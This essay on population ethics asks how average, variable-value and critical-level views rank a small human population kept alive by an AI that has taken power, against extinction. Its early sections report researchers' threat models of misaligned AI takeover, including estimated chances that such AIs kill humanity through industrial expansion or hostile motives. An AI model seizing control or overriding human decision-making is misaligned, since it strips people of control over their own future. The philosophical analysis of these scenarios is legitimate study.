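# How average, variable-value and critical-level views rank a small human population kept by an AI against extinction

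## A human population kept by an AI, and how to score it against extinction

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people ever live and how well their lives go. Its central task is to rank outcomes that contain different numbers of people. A couple deciding whether to have a child faces a small version of this problem, and human extinction is the extreme version because no one lives after it.

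Writers on artificial intelligence have added an outcome between extinction and a long human future. In this outcome, called custody here, an AI takes permanent control of the world and keeps a small human population alive. These people and their descendants live well, but their numbers stay small and they have no say in major decisions. The best outcome in the comparison is a flourishing future, in which a large human population lives well for as long as it can.

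Most people would presumably rank custody above extinction and below the flourishing future. How far above extinction is harder to say, and depends on one's theory of population ethics. On the best-known theory, the total view, custody preserves very little of the value that extinction would lose. Several rival theories are reputed to rank it much higher.

### Why an AI might keep people alive

The case for taking custody seriously starts from how few resources an AI would need to keep people alive. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets it out in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which supposes that AIs with aims badly at odds with their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. If those AIs had no motive to keep people alive, Greenblatt expects that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth that boiled the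 oceans or took the planet apart for materials.

Sparing people would mainly delay such an AI. It would have to build shelters and move people into them, or postpone the most destructive stage of its expansion. Greenblatt guesses that the delay would be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. That would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A comment on an earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, contains a similar estimate, closer to a month than a year.

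Keeping humans alive would take so little that a very weak motive could be enough. Training might give the AI a slight preference for human survival, or another party, such as an alien civilisation it meets later, might reward it for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt also allows for acausal trade, a bargain between parties who never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. The notes give an 85% chance that some small motive exists and a 20% chance that something stops a small motive from being enough. For example, the AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay matters a lot to it, or several AIs might be racing one another for resources. Together, these estimates give about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

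An AI might kill people through industrial growth, to win or secure power, or because it had acquired a motive to harm them. Conditional on a takeover, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 15% from industrial growth, 4% from active motives and 5% from the takeover itself, or roughly 25% in total. The expected death toll, also conditional on a takeover, is about half of the people now alive. In later comments, Greenblatt raised the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%.

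These are guesses by one researcher, Greenblatt, who calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. They cover survival in general, which includes more outcomes than custody. Greenblatt says an AI with only a weak motive to keep people alive might leave them in a shelter while the biosphere outside is destroyed, or preserve them only as scanned minds running on computers. The 75% chance that humanity escapes extinction is therefore an upper limit on the chance of custody in good conditions, which could be much lower.

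The main reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they grant for the sake of argument that an AI might spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on free people getting what they want. They doubt that the result would be pleasant, because the AI's many other preferences would distort such a weak one. Humans who value wild nature might still remove the parasites if they could, and an AI that valued humans would probably make changes to them too.

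"What they want" can also be read in many ways. An AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or it might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that happy humans in a terrarium are a narrow and unlikely outcome. A companion page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, says that survival is possible but extinction is overwhelmingly more likely.

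Another objection is that an AI would need a reason to keep humans alive even if doing so took few resources. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to just anyone who asks. Greenblatt would agree that the AI's motive needs a source.

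A comment on Greenblatt's notes raised a harder form of the objection. A billionth of the reachable universe may be a whole galaxy, and an AI that put each galaxy to its best use would never preserve people if some other use always ranked a little higher. Greenblatt replied that caring slightly can mean setting aside a tiny share of one's resources, however large they turn out to be, and that humans often care in this way. The dispute therefore depends on what structure training gives an AI's preferences, and neither side has much direct evidence about that.

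In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected humanity to end up permanently under the rule of an AI, with luck a benevolent one. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Greenblatt, by contrast, suggests in his notes that on typical worldviews it should not much alter what one does whether a takeover kills 25% of people or 90%, because humanity would lose control of the future in either case. That advice makes sense if survival under an AI recovers little of what a takeover destroys. Whether it does is a question about value that forecasts cannot settle.

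### Outcomes, lives and the zero level

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and sometimes by how much, where an outcome is an entire history of the world. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) frames the question about extinction as a comparison between possible worlds that share the actual past and differ in whether humanity dies out by some date. The people of the Stone Age exist in all of those worlds, but on some theories they still affect the comparison.

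An axiology does not settle what anyone ought to do. A person might hold that an AI would commit a grave wrong by seizing the world, whatever the result, and still want to know how good or bad the result was. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that even philosophers who deny that right action consists in producing the best outcome need some account of better and worse outcomes as part of their theory.

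Nearly all work in the field describes an outcome by listing the people who ever live in it, with a number for each person's lifetime welfare, meaning how good the whole life is for that person. Zero marks a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. A life at 8 is well worth living, and a life at −8 is worth avoiding.

Where zero is set on the welfare scale affects the rankings some theories give, but not others. Suppose someone has set it too low, so that every life scores three points more than it should. A population of a million then appears to hold three million more units of welfare than it does, and a life recorded at 2 is really at −1, a life worth avoiding. Any theory that adds up welfare will give wrong results. A theory that compares only averages will rank outcomes as before, because every average has risen by the same three points.

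On an impersonal view, one outcome can be better than another without being better for any particular person, so adding happy people can be an improvement. On person-affecting views, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, which makes it hard to count the creation of a happy person as a gain.

The total view is impersonal, and so are the average, variable-value and critical-level views that compete with it.

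### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, which equals the number of people who ever live multiplied by their average welfare. A world of 100 people at welfare 10 is as good as one of 200 people at welfare 5, since each has 1,000 units of welfare.

The theory is appealing because, if a good life is a good thing, two are better than one, and the second should not count for less merely because the first exists. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, explains that the theory's main practical implication is that humanity's long-term survival matters greatly, because so many people could live in the future.

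On the total view, a large enough number of people can make up for any loss in quality of life. Ten billion people at welfare 8 have a total welfare of 80 billion. A population whose lives are barely worth living, at welfare 0.01, has a higher total once it contains more than eight trillion people, and so is the better outcome. More generally, the total view implies that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion in the 1980s, and it has led more people to reject the total view than any other objection.

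Rejecting the total view does not avoid the problem, because Parfit also reached the same conclusion without assuming that view. Suppose we add 100 people at welfare 6 to a population of 100 people at welfare 10, without affecting the original group. This is a mere addition, which means it adds lives worth living without making anyone else worse off, and it is hard to see how it could make things worse. Suppose we then compare the enlarged population with one of the same size in which all 200 people are at 8.5. The new population has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality, so it looks better.

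But if the first step made things no worse and the second made them better, then 200 people at 8.5 are better than the original 100 at 10. Repeating the two steps eventually leads to the conclusion that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than the original 100. Anyone who wants to avoid that conclusion has to reject one of the steps. A defender of the average view rejects the first, because adding people lowered the average from 10 to 8.

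Some philosophers accept the conclusion instead. According to *Population Ethics*, they argue that human intuition handles very large numbers badly, and that readers picture a life barely worth living as bad when it is by definition slightly good. They can also point to impossibility theorems, which Greaves describes as proofs that no axiology can satisfy every condition on certain lists, even though each condition looks compelling on its own. Choosing an axiology therefore seems to require deciding which intuition one is least reluctant to give up.

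Three families of rivals give up different things:

- On the average view, the value of an outcome is the mean lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives.
- On a variable-value view, average welfare is multiplied by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling.
- On a critical-level view, each life adds to the value of an outcome only the amount by which its welfare exceeds some fixed level, and a life below that level makes the outcome worse.

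One variant of the critical-level view replaces the single level with a range. Adding a life with welfare in that range makes the outcome neither better nor worse, nor equally good.

People expect these theories to rank custody more favorably than the total view does, because custody's main shortcoming is that it contains few people, and a theory that gives less weight to numbers might count this less heavily against it. The expectation is least secure for critical-level views, which avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but still add up contributions life by life, so that a thousand times as many people at the same welfare make a thousand times the difference.

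### "Better" and "far better"

The lab employee in Teslo's essay ranked permanent rule by an AI above the death of everyone, and he said the difference was large. His ranking is an ordinal claim, since it concerns only the order of outcomes, while his claim about the size of the difference is cardinal.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, state the distinction precisely. They represent an axiology by a value function, which assigns a number to every possible population, with higher numbers for better populations. We can use these numbers only to rank populations, or also to show how much better one population is than another. In the second case, the meaningful quantities are ratios between differences in value.

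Temperature works in the same way. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a third of the step from 10 to 40, and it is still a third in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 18 and 54 degrees. But it makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10, because in Fahrenheit those temperatures are 68 and 50.

"Far better than extinction" therefore needs a second difference to stand beside the first. The natural choice is the difference between extinction and the flourishing future. Writing V for the value function, the share of the gap is

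(V(custody) − V(extinction)) ÷ (V(flourishing future) − V(extinction)).

A share of 0 means custody is exactly as good as extinction, and a share of 1 means it is as good as the flourishing future. A negative share means custody is worse than extinction, provided the flourishing future is better than extinction. The share is a ratio of differences, so it has no units, and one can compare shares on the total and average views without deciding how many units of total welfare equal one unit of average welfare.

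One weakness of the measure is that it depends on reading the value function cardinally, which Tarsney and Thomas call natural but not obligatory. Suppose a theory assigns 2 to extinction, 3 to custody and 8 to the flourishing future. The share is then one sixth. Squaring the values gives 4, 9 and 64, which keeps the outcomes in the same order but cuts the share to one twelfth. Someone who accepts the theory only as a ranking has no reason to prefer either figure.

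The other weakness is that custody can have a high share just because the flourishing future has little value on a theory. If extinction, custody and the flourishing future are worth 0, 1 and 1,000 on one theory, and 0, 1 and 2 on another, custody has a share of 0.1% on the first and 50% on the second. The second share may be higher only because everything a flourishing future would add matters little on that theory, not because custody has any special value. A person who moves from the first theory to the second has reason to feel better about custody compared with the flourishing future, and perhaps reason to care less about which of the three outcomes happens.

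Tarsney and Thomas instead measure how much a catastrophe matters by the welfare that people now alive should be willing to give up for a small reduction in its probability. That figure helps in setting priorities between present and future people, but it is not enough on its own to place custody on a scale between extinction and flourishing.

### The worked case

Scoring custody requires numbers, and one set will serve for every theory.

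Suppose 120 billion people have lived so far, including those alive today, with an average lifetime welfare of 2. The population figure is rounded up from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which estimates that about 117 billion people had been born as of 2022. That estimate is rough because there are no demographic data for more than 99% of the human past, and the Bureau suspects that its method gives too low a total. *Scientific American*'s article of the same title also calls the figure far too small.

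The average of 2 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real one. A low number seems reasonable because almost half of those 117 billion people were born before the year 1, and life expectancy at birth was probably about ten years for most of human history.

In the custody scenario, the AI keeps 10 million people alive at a time, about one for every 800 alive today. Each lives 100 years at welfare 8. The arrangement lasts a thousand, a million or a billion years. At 10 million lives per century, that makes 10⁸, 10¹¹ or 10¹⁴ lives.

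The flourishing future contains 10¹⁷ lives, also at welfare 8. This number comes from Tarsney and Thomas, who suppose that ten billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years and that each lives for a century. In this scenario, humanity stays on Earth at roughly its present numbers until the planet becomes uninhabitable.

In extinction nobody is born after the takeover.

The case makes two simplifications. First, it holds the lifetime welfare of people now alive equal across all three outcomes, although a takeover that ended in extinction would cut billions of lives short, and one that ended in custody might do the same to most people outside the 10 million. This isolates the value of the lives that come afterwards. Second, the case counts only human welfare. It leaves out animals, although past animals greatly outnumber past people. It also leaves out any welfare the AI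 might have. If AIs have welfare and spread across the reachable universe, the human figures could be negligible beside theirs. Mogensen reports the view that digital minds could make the future extremely good or extremely bad, and notes that it is hard to reason in advance about what such minds would be like.

The total view is the easiest to apply. The lives up to now contribute 120 billion × 2, or 2.4 × 10¹¹ units, to every outcome, which is the total under extinction. The flourishing future adds 8 × 10¹⁷ units. Custody adds the amounts below.

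| Length of custody | Lives in custody | Compared with all lives up to now | Welfare added | Share of the gap on the total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10⁸ | under 0.1% | 8 × 10⁸ | one in a billion |
| 1 million years | 10¹¹ | about 83% | 8 × 10¹¹ | one in a million |
| 1 billion years | 10¹⁴ | about 830 times | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.1% |

Each share is the product of three ratios between custody and the flourishing future. Custody holds a thousandth as many people at a time, it lasts for some fraction of the flourishing future's billion years, and its inhabitants are equally well off. In the last row, the two futures last equally long, so the share is 0.1%. In the first row, custody lasts a millionth as long, so the share is a million times smaller.

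Better conditions in custody would not raise its share of the gap much. For a billion years of custody to reach half, each life would need a welfare of 4,000, which is 500 times that of the good lives in the flourishing future. If the AI instead distorted its human population in the ways that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and lives had a welfare of −8, the share would be −0.1%, and extinction would be better on the total view.

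The size of the flourishing future affects the score far more. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a civilisation spread across the stars, with minds running on computers, could support perhaps 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. If the flourishing future held that many lives at the same welfare, a billion years of custody would score 10⁻³⁸. Comparing custody with an Earth-bound flourishing future is therefore generous to custody, but custody's share on the total view is still tiny.

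Even so, a billion years of custody would add more than 3,000 times as much welfare as all human lives so far have contained, and a million years would add more than three times as much. Someone who used human history as the standard of comparison could hold the total view and still call long custody far better than extinction. Only a thousand years of custody looks small on both measures.

The table also shows that the population in custody is small only at any one moment. If it stays at ten million, it will include nearly as many people over a million years as have lived so far, and about 800 times as many over a billion years.

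On the total view, past lives have no effect on the score. Their 2.4 × 10¹¹ units of welfare appear in all three outcomes and cancel when one outcome's value is subtracted from another's. Doubling the estimate of past lives, or deciding that most of them were miserable, would therefore not change any share. Lives that exist at the same welfare levels in every outcome are called the background population. They do not cancel when value depends on an average. Adding a hundred million good lives to 120 billion poorer ones hardly changes the average, whereas adding 10¹⁴ good lives almost entirely determines it.

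## Average utilitarianism over everyone who ever lives

Written as a formula, the average view is

V(X) = total welfare in X ÷ number of people in X.

On this theory, also called average utilitarianism or averagism, population size matters only through its effect on average welfare. A hundred people at welfare 10 and a hundred at welfare 6 give a value of 8, and so do a hundred billion people at 8. The theory assigns no value to an outcome in which nobody ever lives, because there is no average to take, but it can evaluate extinction after a takeover because the 120 billion people who have lived so far still count. In the worked case, their average welfare gives extinction a value of 2.

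### Which average

Average utilitarianism has several versions, which differ in what they average and in what order. In *Average Utilitarianisms*, Hurka (1982) notes that a theory must combine happiness across people and across times, and can either add or average at each step. The order makes no difference to the total view, which only adds, but it can change the verdicts of a theory that averages at either step. Hurka therefore distinguishes six theories. Two average across people and add across times, two average across both, and two add across people and average across times. Tarsney and Thomas count at least twelve versions by including a further choice from Hurka's other work.

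The usual version adds up the welfare within each life and then takes the mean over all the lives in history. Tarsney and Thomas consider it the most plausible version, and its advantage is clearest in cases of killing. Hurka imagines a world in which almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one man enjoys 900, on a scale where the happiest people today reach 10. A theory that averages over the people alive at each moment, and then adds up the moments, favours killing this man because he lowers the average for as long as he lives. The all-time average does not, because his life would still count after his death, and killing him would only make it shorter and so worse.

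As Hurka notes, some theories that leave out the past and average only over future people and times also favour killing anyone below the mean. They would not give extinction a score either, because there would be nobody to average over.

Hurka objects to the all-time version with an argument adapted from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Adding across the times in a life and adding across people are formally the same problem, so adding in one case and averaging in the other needs a justification. A defender could answer that the moments of a life all belong to one person, who can look back on a bad year from a good one, whereas nobody lives through the lives of two people. Hurka doubts that any difference of this kind could justify the different treatment. Averaging within lives as well would treat the two cases alike, but it would imply that someone who had enjoyed 1,000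 units a year and could expect only 900 from now on would do better to die at once.

### Why some people hold the view

Tarsney and Thomas describe the average view as often discussed but rarely endorsed. One of the few defenders they name is the ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) argued that a finite planet cannot have both the largest possible population and the best possible life for each person. At the largest population, people would have enough food to stay alive but nothing to spare for sport, music or a good meal. Hardin concluded that the best population is smaller than the largest the planet could feed.

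That argument supports the average view less than it may seem to, because the total view could also prefer fewer people with better lives if life at the largest size is barely worth living. Greaves (2016) points out in *Extinction risk and population ethics* that other arguments for a smaller population do need the average view. The economist Bernard Gilland, for example, argued that the world is overpopulated because the best diet contains about 40 grams of animal protein a day and the world average is only 29 grams. Someone who holds the total view could accept both figures and reply that the extra people are worth the poorer diet.

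The economist John Harsanyi also defended average utilitarianism, using an argument from impartial choice. Suppose you have to choose between societies, and you will have an equal chance of being anyone in the one you pick. If you care only about your own prospects, you will pick the society with the highest average welfare, because that average is your expected welfare. Harsanyi thought this choice shows which society is morally better, because you have no way to favour yourself when making it.

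Derek Parfit rejected this method in *The Absurd Conclusion*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), because it assumes that the chooser will exist whichever society comes about. Parfit says that choosing a principle about population size on that assumption is like choosing a principle that disadvantages women on the assumption that one will be a man. He describes two possible last generations of humanity. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million people suffer the same agony for fifty years less a day. A self-interested chooser who was certain to exist in either case would prefer Hell Two, although it contains almost a million times as much suffering.

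The all-time average gives a better answer here than the method does. If the chooser could be anyone in history, Hell Two carries a far higher chance of agony than Hell One. It also lowers the mean much more, because the average includes 120 billion better lives. But Parfit's objection that the method assumes the chooser will exist still applies. Someone who is sure to exist loses nothing when a future of 10¹⁷ lives shrinks to one of 10¹⁴ equally good lives. The method therefore gives no weight to the people who would have lived only in the larger future, and the total and average views disagree about whether those people matter.

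Pressman's *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015) starts from the observation that every theory of population ethics seems to have implications that are hard to accept. If so, a bad implication counts against the average view only to the extent that rival theories avoid it without implying something worse.

### Custody on the average view

In the worked case, extinction leaves the average at 2, and the flourishing future raises it to just under 8. Custody falls between them.

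| Length of custody | All-time average | Share of the gap on the average view | Share of the gap on the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 2.005 | 0.08% | one in a billion |
| 1 million years | 4.73 | 45% | one in a million |
| 1 billion years | 7.99 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A short derivation explains the pattern. Let Z be the number of people who have already lived, with average welfare q, and let custody add N people at welfare w. The average then rises by

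(Zq + Nw) ÷ (Z + N) − q = (w − q) × N ÷ (Z + N).

A flourishing future of M people at the same welfare w raises it by (w − q) × M ÷ (Z + M). Dividing the first gain by the second cancels w − q and leaves

share of the gap = [N ÷ (Z + N)] ÷ [M ÷ (Z + M)].

The numerator of this fraction is the proportion of all people in history who live in custody, which is also the chance that Harsanyi's chooser would be one of them. It is under 0.1% if custody lasts a thousand years, 45% if it lasts a million and 99.9% if it lasts a billion. The denominator is so close to 1 that it hardly affects the result. Even 10⁵² lives in the flourishing future, the figure that reduced custody's share to 10⁻³⁸ on the total view, would not change the shares in the table.

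The shares also don't depend on the assumed past average of 2. Raising it to 5, for example, would shrink the gains from custody and from the flourishing future by the same proportion. If it were above 8, both futures would be worse than extinction.

If the two futures are equally good to live in, the comparison depends on how many people live in custody relative to how many lived before it. A population of ten million at a time, each living a century, adds 100,000 lives a year. After 1.2 million years, lives in custody would equal the 120 billion past lives, and the overall average would have moved halfway from the average for past lives to the average for lives in custody. It would have moved 90% of the way after about 11 million years and 99% after about 119 million. With a billion people alive at a time, it would reach the halfway point in 12,000 years.

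On the average view, population size matters a good deal until the people in custody outnumber those who lived before them. Doubling the population during a thousand years of custody would almost double custody's share of all lives, though only from 0.08% to 0.17%. Once custody has lasted a billion years, making the population a thousand times larger would move the overall average by about 0.1% of the gap between average welfare before custody and during it.

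The shares are high partly because the average view puts a low limit on how much value any future can add. Tarsney and Thomas give the example of ten billion existing people at welfare 1. On the average view, raising them all to 2 is better than adding any number of new people at 1.5, even though adding those people would also be an improvement. In the worked case, if nobody lived after us but each of the eight billion people now alive gained one point of lifetime welfare, the all-time average would rise by about 0.07. This gain is about 1% of what the flourishing future adds, compared with one part in a hundred million on the total view. Someone who moves from the total view to the average view should therefore care much less about the long future relative to people alive today.

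### How well people live in custody

Lost quality of life matters far more. The table below keeps the flourishing future at welfare 8 and varies only how well people live during a billion years of custody.

| Welfare in custody | All-time average | Share of the gap on the average view | Share of the gap on the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.99 | 117% | 0.11% |
| 8 | 7.99 | 99.9% | 0.10% |
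| 5 | 5.00 | 50% | 0.06% |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | −8% | 0.02% |
| −8 | −7.99 | −166% | −0.10% |

On the average view, a billion years of custody would be better than the flourishing future if the people in custody had a welfare of 8.01. This would hold even though the AI kept only ten million people, slightly happier than a free humanity could make itself, and 99.9% of the future population never existed. If custody were shorter, welfare would have to be much higher, at about 15 for a million years and more than 7,000 for a thousand years.

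At the bottom of the table, custody does much worse on the average view than on the total view. If lives in custody had a welfare of −8, the loss would be a thousandth of what the flourishing future adds on the total view, but more than the flourishing future adds on the average view. Confidence that custody would be good therefore matters much more on the average view.

The score at 1.5 is harder to accept. The view ranks extinction above a billion years of lives worth living because those lives fall below the past average of 2. In a starker case from Hurka, human lives so far have each contained 100,000 units of happiness, compared with 1,000 in the best real lives today. Then the climate changes, winter disappears, and all later lives will contain only 90,000. The all-time average favours letting humanity die out, even though the people who would have lived would all have been far happier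 than anyone really alive today. Averaging at each moment and adding the results avoids this verdict.

Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) strengthens the objection by adding a benefit for the people who already exist. It compares a million people at welfare 100 with the same million at 101 plus another 99 million at 1. The average falls from 100 to 2, so the average view ranks the second outcome far lower. But the original million prefer it, and the others would rather live at 1 than not at all. Huemer proposes that one outcome is better than another if everyone who would exist in either has a self-interested reason to prefer the first.

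Custody can come close to this case. Suppose custody at 1.5 also gives every person now alive five more points of lifetime welfare than extinction would. It is then better for all eight billion of them, makes no difference to the dead, and gives everyone born later a life worth living. The average is still about 1.5, and the view still prefers extinction. Extinction here is worse for people who already exist, so a defender of the view cannot just reply that people who never exist have no complaint. The defender has to say that an outcome can be worse even though it is better for some people and worse for nobody. Impersonal views allow this, but it is an uncomfortable claim when the alternative is the end of humanity.

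### Adding miserable lives

The average view is harder to defend when lives are bad. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a case called Hell Three, in which sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing. If these people have children, the tyrants will make the children suffer slightly less than their parents. The children's lives would still be much worse than nothing, but they would raise the average, so the average view counts having the children as an improvement.

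The worked case avoids this result only because its past average is positive. A pessimist might put that average at −3, because so many people have died in early childhood. Suppose the pessimist is right, and the AI then keeps people for a billion years, 10¹⁴ in all, each at welfare −1 and so better off never existing. The all-time average rises from −3 to about −1, which is 18% of the way from extinction at −3 to a flourishing future at 8. The average view therefore ranks this custody above extinction, although every life in it makes the world worse on the total view.

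A related problem arises even when the past was good. The Sadistic Conclusion, as Greaves states it, is that adding people with negative welfare to a population is sometimes better than adding people with positive welfare to the same population. The average view implies this because a few miserable lives can lower the mean less than many mildly good ones. In the worked case, a thousand years of custody adds a hundred million lives at −8 and lowers the average from 2 to 1.99, while a billion years at welfare 1 adds 10¹⁴ lives worth living and lowers it to 1.00. The average view therefore ranks the thousand years at −8 higher.

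A defender can point out that the view ranks both of these below extinction, so it would recommend neither if extinction were available. This doesn't help when these are the only two options, and the view's ranking of them against each other still seems wrong.

The defender can also reply, in Pressman's spirit, that rival theories are no better. According to Greaves, standard variable-value views and critical-level views with a positive critical level also imply the Sadistic Conclusion. That is a fair answer to people who hold those views, but not to someone who holds the total view, which avoids the Sadistic Conclusion though it accepts the Repugnant one. The reply also does not help the defender against critical-level views in Hell Three, because those views count every life worth avoiding as a loss if the critical level is zero or more.

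### What people say when asked

Most philosophers regard these cases as reasons to reject the average view. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how other people judge them. One closely resembles Hell Three.

The researchers recruited Americans online and kept 482 after excluding those who failed an attention check or rejected the assumptions. Participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people with one that had the same 1,000 people plus 1,000 more. In the unhappy version, the original people were at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, and the additional people were at −90, −50 or −10. The happy version used the same numbers with the signs reversed. To rule out worries about inequality, the researchers asked participants to assume that the two groups lived too far apart ever to meet. They told some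 participants to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard.

Answers ran from 1 to 7. In the table, 1 means a strong preference for the population with the better average, 4 means both are equally good, and 7 means a strong preference for the population with the better total.

| Welfare of the added people | Happy, quick | Happy, reflective | Unhappy, quick | Unhappy, reflective |
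|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 2.71 | 3.39 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| ±50 | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| ±90 | 4.17 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

Every mean for the unhappy populations is below 4, so on average people preferred the civilisation with an additional thousand miserable people, even when they were at −90. With the added group at ±10, 40% of participants chose the averagist end of the scale and 7% chose the totalist end. At ±90, the figures were 17% and 16%.

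This is weaker support for the average view than it looks. Participants who reflected gave less averagist answers overall, though for unhappy populations alone the change was not statistically significant. When asked directly whether it is good or bad for new unhappy people who are less unhappy than the current average to come into existence, participants said it was bad. About a third of those in the unhappy condition gave a totalist answer to this question after giving averagist answers to the comparisons. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people who see two populations side by side judge each as a whole and don't notice that one is the other with more suffering added.

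Two of the other experiments bear more directly on custody. In one, participants compared equally happy civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed tenfold in size. A strict believer in the average view would have had no preference, again 4 on the scale. The mean favoured the larger population at 5.12 for 1,000 people against 10,000 and at 4.33 for one million against ten million. It slightly favoured the smaller, at 3.71, for one billion against ten billion. The instructions ruled out overcrowding and shortages, but several participants mentioned overcrowding anyway, which may explain some of the decline.

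Another experiment tested how people weigh population size against average welfare. Participants preferred 1,000 people at welfare 100 to a billion people at 50, with a mean of 2.91 for quick answers and 3.55 for reflective ones. But they preferred 100,000 people at 90 to the 1,000 at 100. They accepted slightly lower average welfare in exchange for more people, but wouldn't halve it even for a population a million times larger.

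Part of the explanation may be that people imagine living in each population and ask which life they would rather have. Caviola and colleagues mention a similar possibility, and Huemer considers it a bias, because considering only one's own welfare ignores how many other people get to live. Harsanyi's argument for the average view deliberately uses the same exercise, so if Huemer is right, it shares a weakness with the intuition.

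Two experts evaluated the survey for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. Summarizing their reviews, Reinstein calls the survey a strong start that needs further work before anyone can be reasonably confident about people's intuitions in general.

### Ancient Egypt and the value of survival

If the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether a new life improves the world depends partly on how many people lived in ancient Egypt and how well they lived. Critics find this absurd, and Greaves objects in her 2016 slides that Egyptology could not plausibly bear on what anyone should do now in this way.

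The objection applies to survival as well as to having children. Almost half of all past people were born before the year 1. Suppose their welfare averaged 1 and the rest averaged 3, for an overall average of about 2. A billion years of custody at welfare 1.5 would then be worse than extinction. If archaeologists discovered that ancient lives were much harder than anyone had thought, and averaged −1, the overall average would fall to about 1. Custody would then be better than extinction, although nothing about custody had changed.

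Good custody, at welfare 8, ranks above extinction whenever the average welfare of past people is below 8. The number of past people affects the score but not this ranking. If 240 billion people had lived so far instead of 120 billion, a million years of custody would score 29% instead of 45%, while a billion years would still score 99.8%.

Past lives were mostly short and poor, so a good future would raise the average whatever Egyptologists find out about ancient lives, and the people in a long enough future would outnumber those in the past anyway. The problem is therefore rare in practice, at least while the average covers only humans. Critics would still object, because they think the welfare of the long dead should not matter at all to whether survival is good, even if it never changes the verdict.

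The disagreement is about separability. As Tarsney and Thomas define it, a theory is separable if it ranks two outcomes the same way whether or not we count the people who exist in both at the same welfare level. The total view is separable, which is why past lives cancelled in its scores. The average view is not, and a defender can say that it shouldn't be. Someone who cares about how well human history goes as a whole will judge its last part by its effect on the whole, much as the same last chapter can improve one novel and spoil another. But the people in custody are not there to complete a story, and each of them has a life that is good or bad for them whatever happened in Egypt.

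A defender of this view who finds the objection convincing could leave the dead out of the average, but would then face the problems about killing and about how to score extinction. Another option is to average welfare in each period separately and add up the averages.

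## Averages taken period by period and then added

A theory that averages over the people alive at each moment has no average to take once nobody is alive. It therefore needs an extra rule for empty moments before it can rank extinction, and the choice of rule can determine the ranking.

Two of the theories that Hurka distinguishes combine momentary averages in different ways. Suppose everyone so far has enjoyed 1,000 units of happiness a year and everyone from now on would enjoy 900. One theory adds up the averages and counts empty years as zeros, so every further year of human life makes history better by 900. The other takes the mean of the averages and leaves out empty years, so every further year of human life lowers the mean and extinction is better. Adopting the first rule means making the substantive claim that a year without people is exactly as good as a year full of lives at zero.

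If we add momentary averages, a history can also count as worse even though nobody's life is worse overall. Greaves (2017), in *Climate change and optimum population*, imagines that Joe is more miserable in his youth but has enough extra satisfaction in middle age to make up for it. Suppose he loses 10 units when ten people are alive and gains 10 when twenty are. The first average falls by 1 and the second rises by only 0.5, so their sum falls.

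The same feature makes the early death of a happy but below-average person an improvement. Hurka once replied that any theory about the value of populations would need moral rules against killing alongside it. *Killing and Average Utility* (2010), a blog post, answers that someone who relied on such rules would still have to hope for lightning to kill happy people who are below average.

### Grill's sum of averages

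The Swedish philosopher Kalle Grill keeps the separate averages but takes them over whole lives. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, assigns each person to the year of their birth, finds the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in that year, and adds the results:

V(X) = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ,

where aₜ is the average for people born in year t.

Grill is motivated by the thought that the number of future people does not seem important to many of us, provided there are enough for rich and varied lives and the population continues. We hope that humanity lasts and that people born in 2100 live well, but we do not hope that there will be many of them.

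The choice of birth year matters because, under the obvious alternatives, an early death can again raise the score. Suppose we counted each life in every year it lasted. In one of Grill's examples, two people are born together. The first lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The second either lives to 80 with a welfare of 50 or dies at 70 with a welfare of 48. If both reach 80, the average is 70 in each of 80 years, for a sum of 5,600. If the second dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, for a sum of 5,730. The score rises even though the early death is worse for the person who dies and better for nobody. When a life counts only in its year of birth, an early death can affect the score only by changing how good that life is.

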